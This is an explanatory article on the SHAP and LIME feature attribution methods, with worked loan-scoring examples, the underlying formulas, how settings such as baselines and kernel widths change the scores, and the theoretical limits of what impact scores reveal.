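# SHAP, LIME and human oversight of explanations for large models

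## What are post-hoc explanation tools, and who relies on them?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are methods for explaining the predictions of machine learning models. Both take a prediction from a trained model and give each input a number for its contribution to that prediction. Lenders and insurers use these numbers to explain their decisions, and developers use them to look for faults.

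Suppose a bank uses a model to predict the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, and lends only when the prediction is at least 70%. The model predicts 55% for one applicant, so the bank refuses the loan. The table below shows what a SHAP explanation of that prediction could look like. All its figures are fictitious.

| Input | Applicant's value | Score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
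| *Average prediction for past applicants* | | *80* |
| Debt | 48% of annual income | −18 |
| Missed payments in the past year | 2 | −12 |
| Time in current job | 9 years | +6 |
| Income | £31,000 | −3 |
| Savings | £4,000 | +2 |
| *Prediction for this applicant* | | *55* |

A score's sign shows whether an input raised or lowered the model's prediction. This applicant's debt lowered the predicted probability of repayment, and nine years in the same job raised it. Whether a negative score is bad for the applicant depends on what the model predicts. If the bank's model predicted default instead of repayment, the debt would have a positive score. SHAP's *waterfall plot*, a chart of a single prediction, shows positive scores in red and negative scores in blue.

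Each score is in the units of the model's output, so a reader can compare scores with each other. Debt moved this prediction three times as far as job tenure did, in the opposite direction. The scores sum to −25 percentage points, which is the change from 80% to 55%. For one popular type of classifier, however, SHAP by default reports log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". A score of −1 on that scale does not correspond to a fixed number of percentage points.

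Every score in the table is also relative to a reference point, here the average of 80%. If the bank compared the applicant only with people whose loans it had approved, and their average was 90%, the scores would have to account for a gap of 35 points instead of 25, and their order could change. *Shapley Values*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives a real example in which a model predicts that a penguin is probably male. With all penguins in the data as the reference, most features lowered the predicted probability that the bird was female, while its bill length raised it. When the same model's prediction for the same bird was explained using only penguins of its own species as the reference, body weight became the main reason for the low probability.

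The same chapter warns against the common mistake of taking the −18 for debt to mean that a model built without any information on debt would have predicted 73%.

### The basic terms

A model here is a function that turns an input, such as an application form, into an output, such as a probability. The numbers inside the function are its parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a large body of examples. A feature is one part of the input that the model uses, such as an applicant's income, a pixel or a word. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so each token can count as a feature.

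SHAP and LIME are feature attribution methods, which explain a model's output by giving each feature a number called its impact score. The explanations are post-hoc (Latin for "after this") because a separate method produces them after training, without changing the model. The baseline is the reference input or data that stands in for features treated as absent. In the loan example, the baseline is the set of past applicants.

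The table is a local explanation because it concerns one prediction. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour across many predictions, for instance by ranking features by their influence on all of the bank's decisions. A reader cannot safely infer one from the other. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, points out that a feature that matters a great deal overall may matter little in a particular case, and vice versa.

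People often say that large models have "millions of variables", which can mean either features or parameters. A photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million pixels, each with three colour values, and these are features. OpenAI's GPT-3, now an old language model, has 175 billion parameters, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors. A model with many parameters can have few features in its input, since a ten-word question gives GPT-3 only a dozen or so tokens to read. SHAP and LIME score only features, and large numbers of features raise different problems from large numbers of parameters.

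### Models that need no separate explanation

Some models are simple enough to read. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, says that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. For example, the bank could have used a short decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question asks whether the applicant's debt is above 40% of income, and the second asks whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past year. The bank refuses the loan if either answer is yes, and otherwise lends. Anyone holding this tree can see that the applicant above failed at the first question, and that savings and job tenure played no part. They can also see that paying off some debt would not have been enough, because the missed payments would then have led to a refusal at the second question.

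Banks use more complicated models because these often predict better. Gradient boosting was the most common type in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, and made up 32% of all reported uses. A gradient boosting model typically adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. A person could read any one tree but would learn very little about the total from it. Such models also contain interactions, where the combined effect of two or more features differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, high debt may count for more when the applicant has just changed jobs, so no single weight describes the effect of debt.

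A post-hoc tool explains a model by producing a second, simpler model that approximates it, which Lundberg and Lee call an "explanation model". Because the explanation is an approximation, it can be wrong. The main technical worry about SHAP and LIME is therefore faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. A short decision tree avoids this problem because the tree itself is the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, so they ask only that it match the model's behaviour in the neighbourhood of the case being explained.

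### Explainability and interpretability

Policy documents mostly use the word "explainability" and academic papers mostly use "interpretability", often for the same thing. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues separate them. They define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain to a human why a model produced an output, and interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand how the model's inner workings produced it. By these definitions, a model can be explainable without being interpretable, but not the reverse. Both are matters of degree, so a supervisor may well find that a model is explainable only to a certain extent.

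The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the terms the other way round. In its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk management framework that NIST is now revising, explainability is about "how" and interpretability is about "why". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority describes explainability as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, which is close to the paper's own definition of interpretability. The OECD's definition centres on whether the people affected by an outcome can understand how it came about.

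What a rule requires when it calls for an "explainable" model depends on the definition. The loan table gives reasons for an output but doesn't represent any mechanism inside the model. It would count towards explainability for the Financial Stability Institute, whereas NIST defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation. The names of the tools don't clarify the terms, since the "I" in LIME stands for "interpretable". Research on a network's internal computations, rather than only its inputs and outputs, is called mechanistic interpretability, where "interpretability" has the Financial Stability Institute's meaning.

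### Who uses the explanations, and for what

Finance has unusually good figures on the use of explanation tools. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 81% of the firms using AI applied some explainability method. The most common were general rankings of feature importance, at 72%, and SHAP, at 64%. The survey drew 118 responses and counted firms that used a method at all, so it doesn't show how many of their models the method covered or whether anyone acted on the results. The models in use have also changed since then. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems that firms reported in the 2026 edition, according to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, accounted for 17% of uses. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that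 the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two editions, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Still, the 64% figure for SHAP comes from a time when most models in use were of older and smaller kinds.

Whether an explanation is good depends on who is reading it. A developer wants to find faults, ideally before the model goes into use. One typical fault is reliance on a spurious feature, which predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model that learns from the ID number will score well in tests on the same data and fail on new patients. They argue that this fault would be hard to detect from the predictions and raw data alone, but that a list of impact scores would include the ID number.

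The operator is the person who receives an output and has to decide whether to accept it. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor whose model predicts flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor compares the list with medical knowledge that the model may lack. The example illustrates how a doctor could use the list, but it is not itself evidence that doctors decide better with one. Such operators provide one form of human oversight, which means people checking a model or its outputs with the knowledge and power to correct or stop it. Many firms rely on this oversight. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, and firms had designed about a quarter of those so that a human oversees the critical or ambiguous decisions.

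Auditors and regulators need to establish whether the model behaves acceptably across all applicants and whether the firm meets its legal duties. They are therefore less interested in any single applicant, lean towards global explanations and want more technical detail. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the Swiss financial regulator FINMA looked more closely at explainability where a firm had to justify its decisions to clients, investors or FINMA itself. It examined what drives the outputs and how the application behaves under different conditions.

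People affected by a decision usually need a short explanation of their own case. An applicant refused by a bank wants to know why, whether the bank made a mistake, and what they could do about it. A table of scores is little help with the last question because, as *Shapley Values* notes, the scores do not support statements about how the prediction would change if the applicant earned a little more. A counterfactual explanation is more useful here because it states which change to the input would have changed the output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of a mortgage that the lender would have approved if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower.

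Explanations given to customers can also leave out information that the scores contain. The same paper quotes a sample explanation from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, in which driving history had a "40% impact" on a policyholder's premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. Without signs or a reference point, the customer cannot tell whether their driving history raised or lowered the premium, or in comparison with whom.

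### Origins

The older of the two ideas behind these tools comes from cooperative game theory, the study of players who gain by acting together. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced what is now called the Shapley value in 1951 and published it in 1953. It divides a total among contributors by averaging what each adds to every possible group of the others. Shapley wanted a way to put a value on playing a game, rather than to explain predictions. *A value for n-person games*, the original paper (reissued online by Cambridge University Press in 2009), starts from the assumption that players can evaluate every prospect before them, including having to play a game. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described the result as a measure of a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

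Several researchers had already applied Shapley's rule to statistical models when Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016. LIME instead explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around it. A year later, Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME, two methods for neural networks and three earlier methods based on Shapley's work all explain a prediction as a sum of separate contributions. They also proved that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values satisfy three properties they considered desirable, and they proposed SHAP as the common measure.

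## How do LIME and SHAP calculate the impact of each variable?

LIME and SHAP both measure a feature's impact by removing features from the input and recording how the model's output changes. LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP need only the model's output for each altered input, not its parameters. The two methods differ in how they turn these outputs into scores, as an example with three features shows.

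Suppose a bank's model gives each loan applicant a score out of 100. One applicant has a high income (I), low debt (D) and a late payment (L), and scores 62. The table gives the score for each combination of these three features, with the others absent. The figures are again fictitious.

| Features present | Model's score |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| I | 50 |
| D | 45 |
| L | 30 |
| I and D | 65 |
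| I and L | 35 |
| D and L | 35 |
| I, D and L | 62 |

Most models cannot run with a blank in the input, so the software replaces the values of absent features. To get the 50 for high income alone, it keeps this applicant's income, fills in the debt and payment history of past applicants, runs the model on each combination and averages the results. The 40 is the average when all three values come from past applicants. An explanation must divide the 22-point difference between 40 and 62 among the three features.

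There is no obvious way to calculate each feature's impact, because the features interact. High income adds 10 points when the other two features are absent (from 40 to 50) but 27 points when both are present (from 35 to 62). LIME and SHAP can both be understood as averaging such differences, with different weights.

### LIME

LIME first describes the input in parts that a person would recognise, marking each part 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. These simplified inputs need not be the features that the model uses. For example, a text classifier may work on long lists of numbers computed from the words, while LIME records only which words occur. For a photograph, the parts are "superpixels", which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. The loan applicant is written as (1, 1, 1) because all three parts are present.

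LIME then makes altered copies of the input. For each copy, it randomly chooses how many parts to keep, and then which ones. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method and its many variants, describes the usual way to replace the missing parts in each type of data. In an image, LIME fills the missing patch with a reference value, such as the average pixel intensity. In a text, it deletes the word or substitutes a placeholder, and in a table, it replaces the original value with a randomly drawn value or a fixed reference value.

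The model then produces an output for every copy, and LIME weights each copy by how close it is to the original. Finally, LIME fits a linear model to these weighted results. The linear model's inputs are the ones and zeros, and its coefficients are the impact scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation problem:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

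Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the case to explain, and $g$ is a candidate explanation from some family $G$ of simple models. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces the model's outputs near $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. The explanation $\xi(x)$ is the candidate with the lowest total. For linear explanations, the error term and the weights are

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

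where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is its list of ones and zeros, and $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original. The weighting function $\pi_x$ is known as the kernel, and $\sigma$ is its width. An unaltered copy has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows. A small $\sigma$ makes it fall quickly.

The penalty $\Omega$ limits an explanation to K features, because it is zero for explanations that use at most K and infinite for longer ones. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate them. They select K features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the weights of those features by least squares.

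If the model chooses among several classes, LIME explains each one separately. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a photograph that Google's Inception network labelled "electric guitar" with probability 0.32, "acoustic guitar" with 0.24 and "Labrador" with 0.21. They limited each of the three explanations to ten superpixels. The one for "electric guitar", the wrong answer, highlighted the fretboard.

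The loan example can do without random copies, because three features have only eight combinations. As a simplified stand-in for LIME, suppose that all eight have equal weight and that K sets no limit. The best-fitting coefficient for each feature is then the average score with the feature minus the average score without it:

- High income: (50 + 65 + 35 + 62)/4 − (40 + 45 + 30 + 35)/4 = 53 − 37.5 = **15.5**
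- Low debt: (45 + 65 + 35 + 62)/4 − (40 + 50 + 30 + 35)/4 = 51.75 − 38.75 = **13**
- Late payment: (30 + 35 + 35 + 62)/4 − (40 + 50 + 45 + 65)/4 = 40.5 − 50 = **−9.5**

These sum to 19, which is 3 points short of the actual rise. The fit also has a constant of 35.75, so it predicts 35.75 + 19 = 54.75 for this applicant instead of 62. Over all eight combinations, the fit accounts for 86% of the variation in the scores (its R²), but its largest error is on the applicant whose score it is meant to explain. LIME's software reports the R² with each explanation, but a reader who sees only the variables' scores will miss it.

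### SHAP

Shapley's rule adds the features one at a time and credits each with the change in the score when it is added. Because that change depends on which features are already present, the rule averages it over all possible orders, of which there are six for three features.

| Order of arrival | High income | Low debt | Late payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, D, L | +10 | +15 | −3 |
| I, L, D | +10 | +27 | −15 |
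| D, I, L | +20 | +5 | −3 |
| D, L, I | +27 | +5 | −10 |
| L, I, D | +5 | +27 | −10 |
| L, D, I | +27 | +5 | −10 |
| **Average** | **+16.5** | **+14** | **−8.5** |

In the first row, high income raises the score from 40 to 50, low debt raises it to 65, and the late payment lowers it to 62. The changes in every row sum to 22, so the average changes for the three variables also sum to 22.

The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

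$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is a group that does not include feature $i$, $|S|$ is the number of features in that group, and $v(S)$ is the model's score when only that group is present. The bracket is the change that feature $i$ makes when it joins the group. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly that group comes before feature $i$. With three features, it equals 1/3 when the group is empty, 1/6 when it has one member and 1/3 when it has two. For high income this gives

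10 × 1/3 + 20 × 1/6 + 5 × 1/6 + 27 × 1/3 = 16.5

The equally weighted linear fit uses the same four differences but gives each a weight of 1/4, so the result is (10 + 20 + 5 + 27)/4 = 15.5. Shapley's rule gives more weight to the cases where a feature is added first or last.

Each feature's score differs by one point between the methods because of a three-way interaction. Individually, the features change the model's score by +10, +5 and −10. High income and low debt together add 10 more than their separate effects, and high income with a late payment subtracts another 5. Starting from 40, these effects give a score of 50. The actual score is 62, so the remaining 12 points appear only when all three features are present. Shapley's rule divides these points equally, giving each feature 4. The linear fit gives each feature a quarter of them, or 3 points, and leaves the last 3 unassigned. Both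 methods split two-way interactions in half, so they would have agreed without the three-way interaction.

### Why these scores and not others

Lundberg and Lee defend Shapley values by listing properties that any additive explanation should have. In an additive explanation, a prediction is presented as a constant plus one number per feature.

**Local accuracy** requires the constant and the scores to sum to the model's output for the case being explained. In the loan example, 40 + 16.5 + 14 − 8.5 = 62. The linear fit gives 54.75, so it does not meet this requirement.

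**Missingness** requires a feature missing from the original input to receive a score of zero. For instance, a word that does not occur in a text gets no credit for the text's classification. Every method that Lundberg and Lee examined has this property.

**Consistency** means that if a feature contributes at least as much in a new version of a model as in the old one, whichever other features are present, the impact assigned to it must not fall. Suppose the bank retrains its model and the table changes only in the score with all three features, which rises from 62 to 68. Low debt now contributes 33 points instead of 27 when it is added last, and its other contributions are unchanged, so its Shapley value rises from 14 to 16. Without consistency, a developer could make a model rely more on a feature and see the impact assigned to that feature fall.

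Lundberg and Lee's main theorem states that Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three properties. This is wrong as stated, but simple to repair. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a mathematics thesis by van Batenburg (2025), constructs other scores with all three properties. The method removes the features from the full input in one fixed order and gives each feature the resulting change as its score. If the order is income, debt, late payment, the loan scores are 27, 5 and −10, which also sum to 22. But if debt goes first, debt gets 27 and income gets 5, so the scores depend on an arbitrary order.

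The missing condition is symmetry, which requires two features to receive equal scores if they contribute equally to every group of the other features. Lundberg and Lee believed that consistency implied symmetry. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016), their earlier version, had included symmetry as a separate assumption. Van Batenburg restores it, limits both symmetry and consistency to the features present in the input, and proves that Shapley values are then the only solution. He also found that the formula printed in the 2017 theorem has the wrong weights and fails local accuracy. The formula above is correct. None of this affects people who use the scores, since few people would defend scores that depend on the order in which features are listed.

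The theorem matters in practice only if people want the properties it assumes. Lundberg and Lee tested this by asking people recruited online to divide credit in two small puzzles. In one, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, but 2 if the patient had both. In the other, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned $5, because their pay depended on the best result among them. Shapley's rule gives the two symptoms 1 point each, and the three men $3, $2 and nothing. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods tested. With 30 participants in one puzzle and 52 in the other, this is modest evidence that the rule matches people's sense of fair division, but it doesn't show that the scores help anyone judge a model.

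### Kernel SHAP

The formula needs the model's output for every group of features, and the number of groups doubles with each feature added. SHAP's general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, therefore estimates the scores from a sample of groups. It does so with LIME's own procedure, a weighted linear fit to the outputs for altered copies. Lundberg and Lee showed that this fit returns Shapley values if it has no complexity penalty and uses one particular kernel:

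$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

$M$ is the number of simplified inputs and $|z'|$ is the number present in a given copy. The binomial term counts the groups of that size. When no features or all features are present, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the fit must match those two outputs exactly.

In the loan example, each of the six partial groups has the same weight, 2/(3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3. The constant must be 40 and the scores must sum to 22. Within those limits, least squares finds the scores closest to the six partial results. High income adds 10 points when it arrives first and 27 when it arrives last, so the best compromise for it alone would be the midpoint, 18.5. The midpoints for low debt (5 and 27) and the late payment (−10 and −3) are 16 and −6.5. The three midpoints sum to 28, which is 6 too many, and subtracting 2 from each gives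 the final scores of 16.5, 14 and −8.5.

The equally weighted fit and Kernel SHAP both give the six partial groups equal weight here. They differ only in that Kernel SHAP must match the model's output exactly for the empty and full groups. With more features, Kernel SHAP's weights also vary by group size. For ten features, a group of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a group of five. LIME's kernel would give the group of nine a high weight and the group of one a low weight, because only the group of nine is close to the original input. Kernel SHAP's weighting is therefore not local in LIME's sense. It favours groups that show a feature's effect when almost none or almost all of the other features are present.

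The choice of kernel can greatly affect the explanation. Lundberg and Lee's 2016 paper compared the two kernels on a decision tree with ten features. LIME's standard kernel reversed the direction of some estimated effects, so some features that raised the prediction in one explanation lowered it in the other.

### Tree SHAP

For models made of decision trees, including the gradient boosting models that banks often use, a faster method called Tree SHAP gives exact values. It dates from 2018, and *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) calls it TreeExplainer. Unlike LIME and Kernel SHAP, Tree SHAP uses the model's internal structure.

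Tree SHAP makes use of a tree's limited number of paths. When a split depends on an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the share of training examples that went each way. If 30% of past applicants went down a branch that ends in a score of 70, and the rest went down one that ends in 40, the result is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49. The algorithm tracks all the groups of features at once as it moves down the tree, so it doesn't have to list them. Adding up the Shapley values of the separate trees gives those of the whole boosted model.

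Because Tree SHAP does not sample, running it twice gives the same scores. It also corrected a fault in an earlier shortcut for trees, which considered features only in the order they appear along the decision path. Lundberg and colleagues tested the shortcut on trees that give a positive answer only if several conditions all hold. The conditions are equally necessary, but the shortcut gave much less credit to those near the top of the tree. Tree SHAP gives them equal credit because it averages over all orders.

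### From single cases to a global ranking

To rank features across many predictions, the usual method takes the absolute value of each local score, which drops the minus signs, and averages over the cases:

$$\Phi_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_{ij}|$$

Here $\phi_{ij}$ is the score of feature $j$ for case $i$, and $n$ is now the number of cases. Suppose the bank generates explanations for two more applicants.

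| | Income | Debt | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | +16.5 | +14 | −8.5 |
| Second applicant | −15 | +4 | +1.5 |
| Third applicant | −4.5 | +6 | −11 |
| Plain average | −1 | +8 | −6 |
| **Average of absolute values** | **12** | **8** | **7** |

Income ranks first. It would have ranked last under a plain average, because its large positive and negative effects nearly cancel out. Because the ranking ignores the signs of the effects, it doesn't show their direction.

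An average also cannot distinguish a feature that matters a little for everyone from one that matters a lot for a few people. Lundberg and colleagues found many features of the second kind in a model of the risk of death over twenty years, trained on 14,407 people and 79 features. Some medical measurements had a low global rank but a very large effect on the predictions for the few people whose results were far outside the normal range. They recommend a chart with one dot per person for each feature, which shows both the direction of the effects and the rare extremes.

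LIME's weights can also produce a global ranking of variables. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues score each word by the square root of the sum of its absolute weights, then use the scores to select a varied set of examples for a person to read.

### Choices that change the scores

Users of Kernel SHAP have to supply the baseline data that stands in for absent features, and their choice affects the scores. The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, where each Shapley value is the feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and the baseline average (if the features are independent). Suppose every £1,000 of income adds half a point and an applicant earns £50,000. The score for income is +7.5 if the baseline is past applicants with an average income of £35,000, but +2.5 if it is approved applicants with an average of £45,000.

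SHAP's documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference value or a summary of the data for larger ones. The software sometimes automatically uses only a sample of the data supplied. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), it has logged a message when this happens since version 0.52.0, released in May.

SHAP can also fill in the missing values in more than one way. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses a conditional average, which draws on cases that resemble this one in the features that are present. If only the loan applicant's high income is present, the missing debts and payment records come from other high earners. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025) point out in *midr* that this average is hard to estimate from real data, so in practice SHAP software often draws the missing values from everyone in the baseline. The two methods agree when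 the features are independent, but otherwise they can give different scores for the same model and applicant, both properly called SHAP values.

Kernel SHAP by default tests 2,048 groups plus two for each feature. With 20 features, that makes 2,088 groups out of about a million. LIME's documentation gives a default of 5,000 altered copies for tables and 1,000 for images. Since the copies are random, a second run can produce different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to make LIME fairly robust to this noise, but Knab and colleagues and *Regional Explanations* (2026) later listed instability between runs among the method's known problems. Fixing the random seed makes every run draw the same copies, so the explanation becomes repeatable but no more accurate.

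LIME's default kernel width for tabular data is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, or about 1.3 for three features. The table below applies the published kernel to all eight combinations of features in the loan example, using the square root of the number of features removed as the distance.

| Method | High income | Low debt | Late payment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's kernel, width 0.75 | 23.1 | 22.3 | −5.5 | 39.9 |
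| LIME's kernel, width 1.3 | 18.2 | 16.4 | −8.2 | 26.4 |
| Equal weights (a very large width) | 15.5 | 13.0 | −9.5 | 19.0 |
| Shapley values | 16.5 | 14.0 | −8.5 | 22.0 |

As the width shrinks, the scores approach the effect of removing each feature on its own from the complete input, which is 27 for high income, 27 for low debt and −3 for the late payment. Measuring this effect is legitimate, but it doesn't divide the 22 points among the features. In this example, the order of the features stays the same, but the late payment effect shrinks from more than half the size of the income effect to less than a quarter.

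There is no agreed rule for setting the width. *Green LIME* (2025) argues for a small width where the model's output changes in a highly non-linear way, but adds that choosing a sensible value is difficult or impossible without knowing the shape of the model. People generally use LIME because they don't know that shape. For tables, the software by default draws the altered copies around the average of the training data instead of the case being explained, so the kernel alone makes the explanation local unless the user changes this setting.

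For tabular data, LIME shows at most K features, ten by default. In the equally weighted loan example, K = 2 would keep income and debt at 15.5 and 13 but leave out the late payment, so the applicant would not see why the score wasn't higher. Since version 0.47.0, Kernel SHAP has also selected ten features by default, and it gives the rest a score of zero. In a model with 50 features, a zero may therefore mean either that a feature had no effect or that ten others ranked above it.

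SHAP scores depend on which variables are grouped into one feature. Suppose the bank treats income and debt as a single feature called "finances". The model and its outputs stay the same, but only two orders of arrival remain. Finances score (25 + 32)/2 = 28.5, less than the 30.5 that income and debt had together. The late payment's score also changes, from −8.5 to (−10 − 3)/2 = −6.5.

Grouping can also hide an effect. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole image, so no explanation based on the presence or absence of patches can show its effect.

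Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, used real data to study how the way a feature is represented affects SHAP scores. They trained a model to predict whether people in Virginia earned more than $50,000 a year, and used SHAP to explain its prediction for one person. When age was given in years, it was the most important feature, and its score had an absolute value of 0.99. They then divided age into 12 equal ranges and replaced each person's age with the median for their range. The model was the same, but the absolute value of the score for age fell to 0.37 and its rank fell to fifth. In some other cases, age moved by as many as 20 places.

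Categories raise the same problem. Software often turns a feature such as race into several yes-or-no columns, each with its own score, and Hwang and colleagues add these scores together to estimate the overall effect. They found that merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category could bring the score for race close to zero. Analysts group ages and categories for ordinary reasons, but a lender could do it deliberately to make a protected characteristic look unimportant. Local accuracy would not expose the change, because the scores in each version still sum to the output they explain.

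## What does an impact score reveal about a model's behaviour?

In the three-feature loan example, the late payment has a SHAP score of −8.5, but without it the applicant would have scored only 3 points higher, 65 instead of 62. Many people would misread the −8.5 as that difference. It is the late payment's average effect over all six orders in which the features can be added, and in four of them the late payment lowers the score by 10 or 15 points. A SHAP score can also understate the effect of removing a feature. Low debt has a SHAP score of 14, but removing it from the full case would lower the applicant's score by 27 points.

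The method replaces the late payment with values from past applicants, some of whom also paid late, so even the 3 points are not a forecast for an applicant with a clean record.

A score of zero is just as easy to misread. *Null importance* (2026) points out that a feature that changes the output may still score zero, because its contributions to different groups can cancel. A redundant feature can also have a positive score. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example with three quantities in a chain, each equal to the one before plus random noise, and an outcome equal to the third plus noise. Once the third quantity is known, the first adds no information about the outcome. Yet when Shapley's rule divides the 3 units of variation that the quantities explain, the first gets 1/3, the second 5/6 and the third 11/6. The first gets its share from the orders in which it is added before the other two. These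 scores measure a contribution to accuracy across a dataset rather than to one prediction, but the averaging works the same way.

A SHAP score measures how far a feature's value moves the model's output away from the baseline average, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that this is rarely what people want from an explanation. They advise against using such scores except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

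### The impossibility theorem

People usually want to know what the model would do if a feature changed. An applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and a developer may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the model's reading of it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP scores alone cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than guessing.

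Their theorem covers every feature attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is **complete** if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and the baseline average, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is **linear** if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a straight path from the baseline to the case. LIME is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it.

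The theorem depends on two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. If an applicant asks about incomes within £5,000 of their own, for example, the baseline needs to include only one past applicant whose income is further away. The second assumption is that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in any way inside that range and to follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not.

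Suppose someone must decide from the scores whether a model's output rises or falls with income near a given applicant. Let $\Phi(f)$ be the scores for model $f$, and let $h$ be the person's rule, which gives the probability of answering "falls". Specificity is the probability of correctly answering "rises", and sensitivity is the probability of correctly answering "falls". Each is the worst case over all the models for which that answer is true:

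$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{rises}}} \bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{falls}}} h(\Phi(f))$$

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for every possible rule,

$$\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens}$$

A perfect rule would have a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "falls" gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The two measures add up to 1 in both cases, and no rule based on the scores can guarantee a higher sum.

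The proof constructs two models that behave differently but give a feature the same impact score. Suppose income is the only feature and both models output 62 for an applicant who earns £50,000. Near £50,000, one model's output rises with income and the other's falls. Completeness fixes the score for income at 62 minus the model's average output over the baseline. That average also depends on incomes far from £50,000, where each model can follow a straight line of any slope. If the slopes are chosen so that both averages are 55, income scores +7 in both models. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

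The same construction can combine any score with any local behaviour. We therefore cannot conclude from a positive score that the output would rise with the feature, or from a zero score that it would stay the same. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule on who could join a trial had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

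A worst-case bound does not show how often real models behave like this. Any rule for reading the scores will fail on some models in the class, but a particular bank's model may not be one of them. The bound also does not apply to someone who knows more than the scores, such as that the model's output always rises with income. The proof covers only the version of SHAP that draws missing values from everyone in the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the version that uses a conditional average, but it would need a different proof.

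They also show that the score can be misleading even for very simple models. They consider the models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $n$ fixed and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain the output at $x = 1$. If $x^n$ averages between 1/2 and 1 over the baseline, the score and the model's slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of these models.

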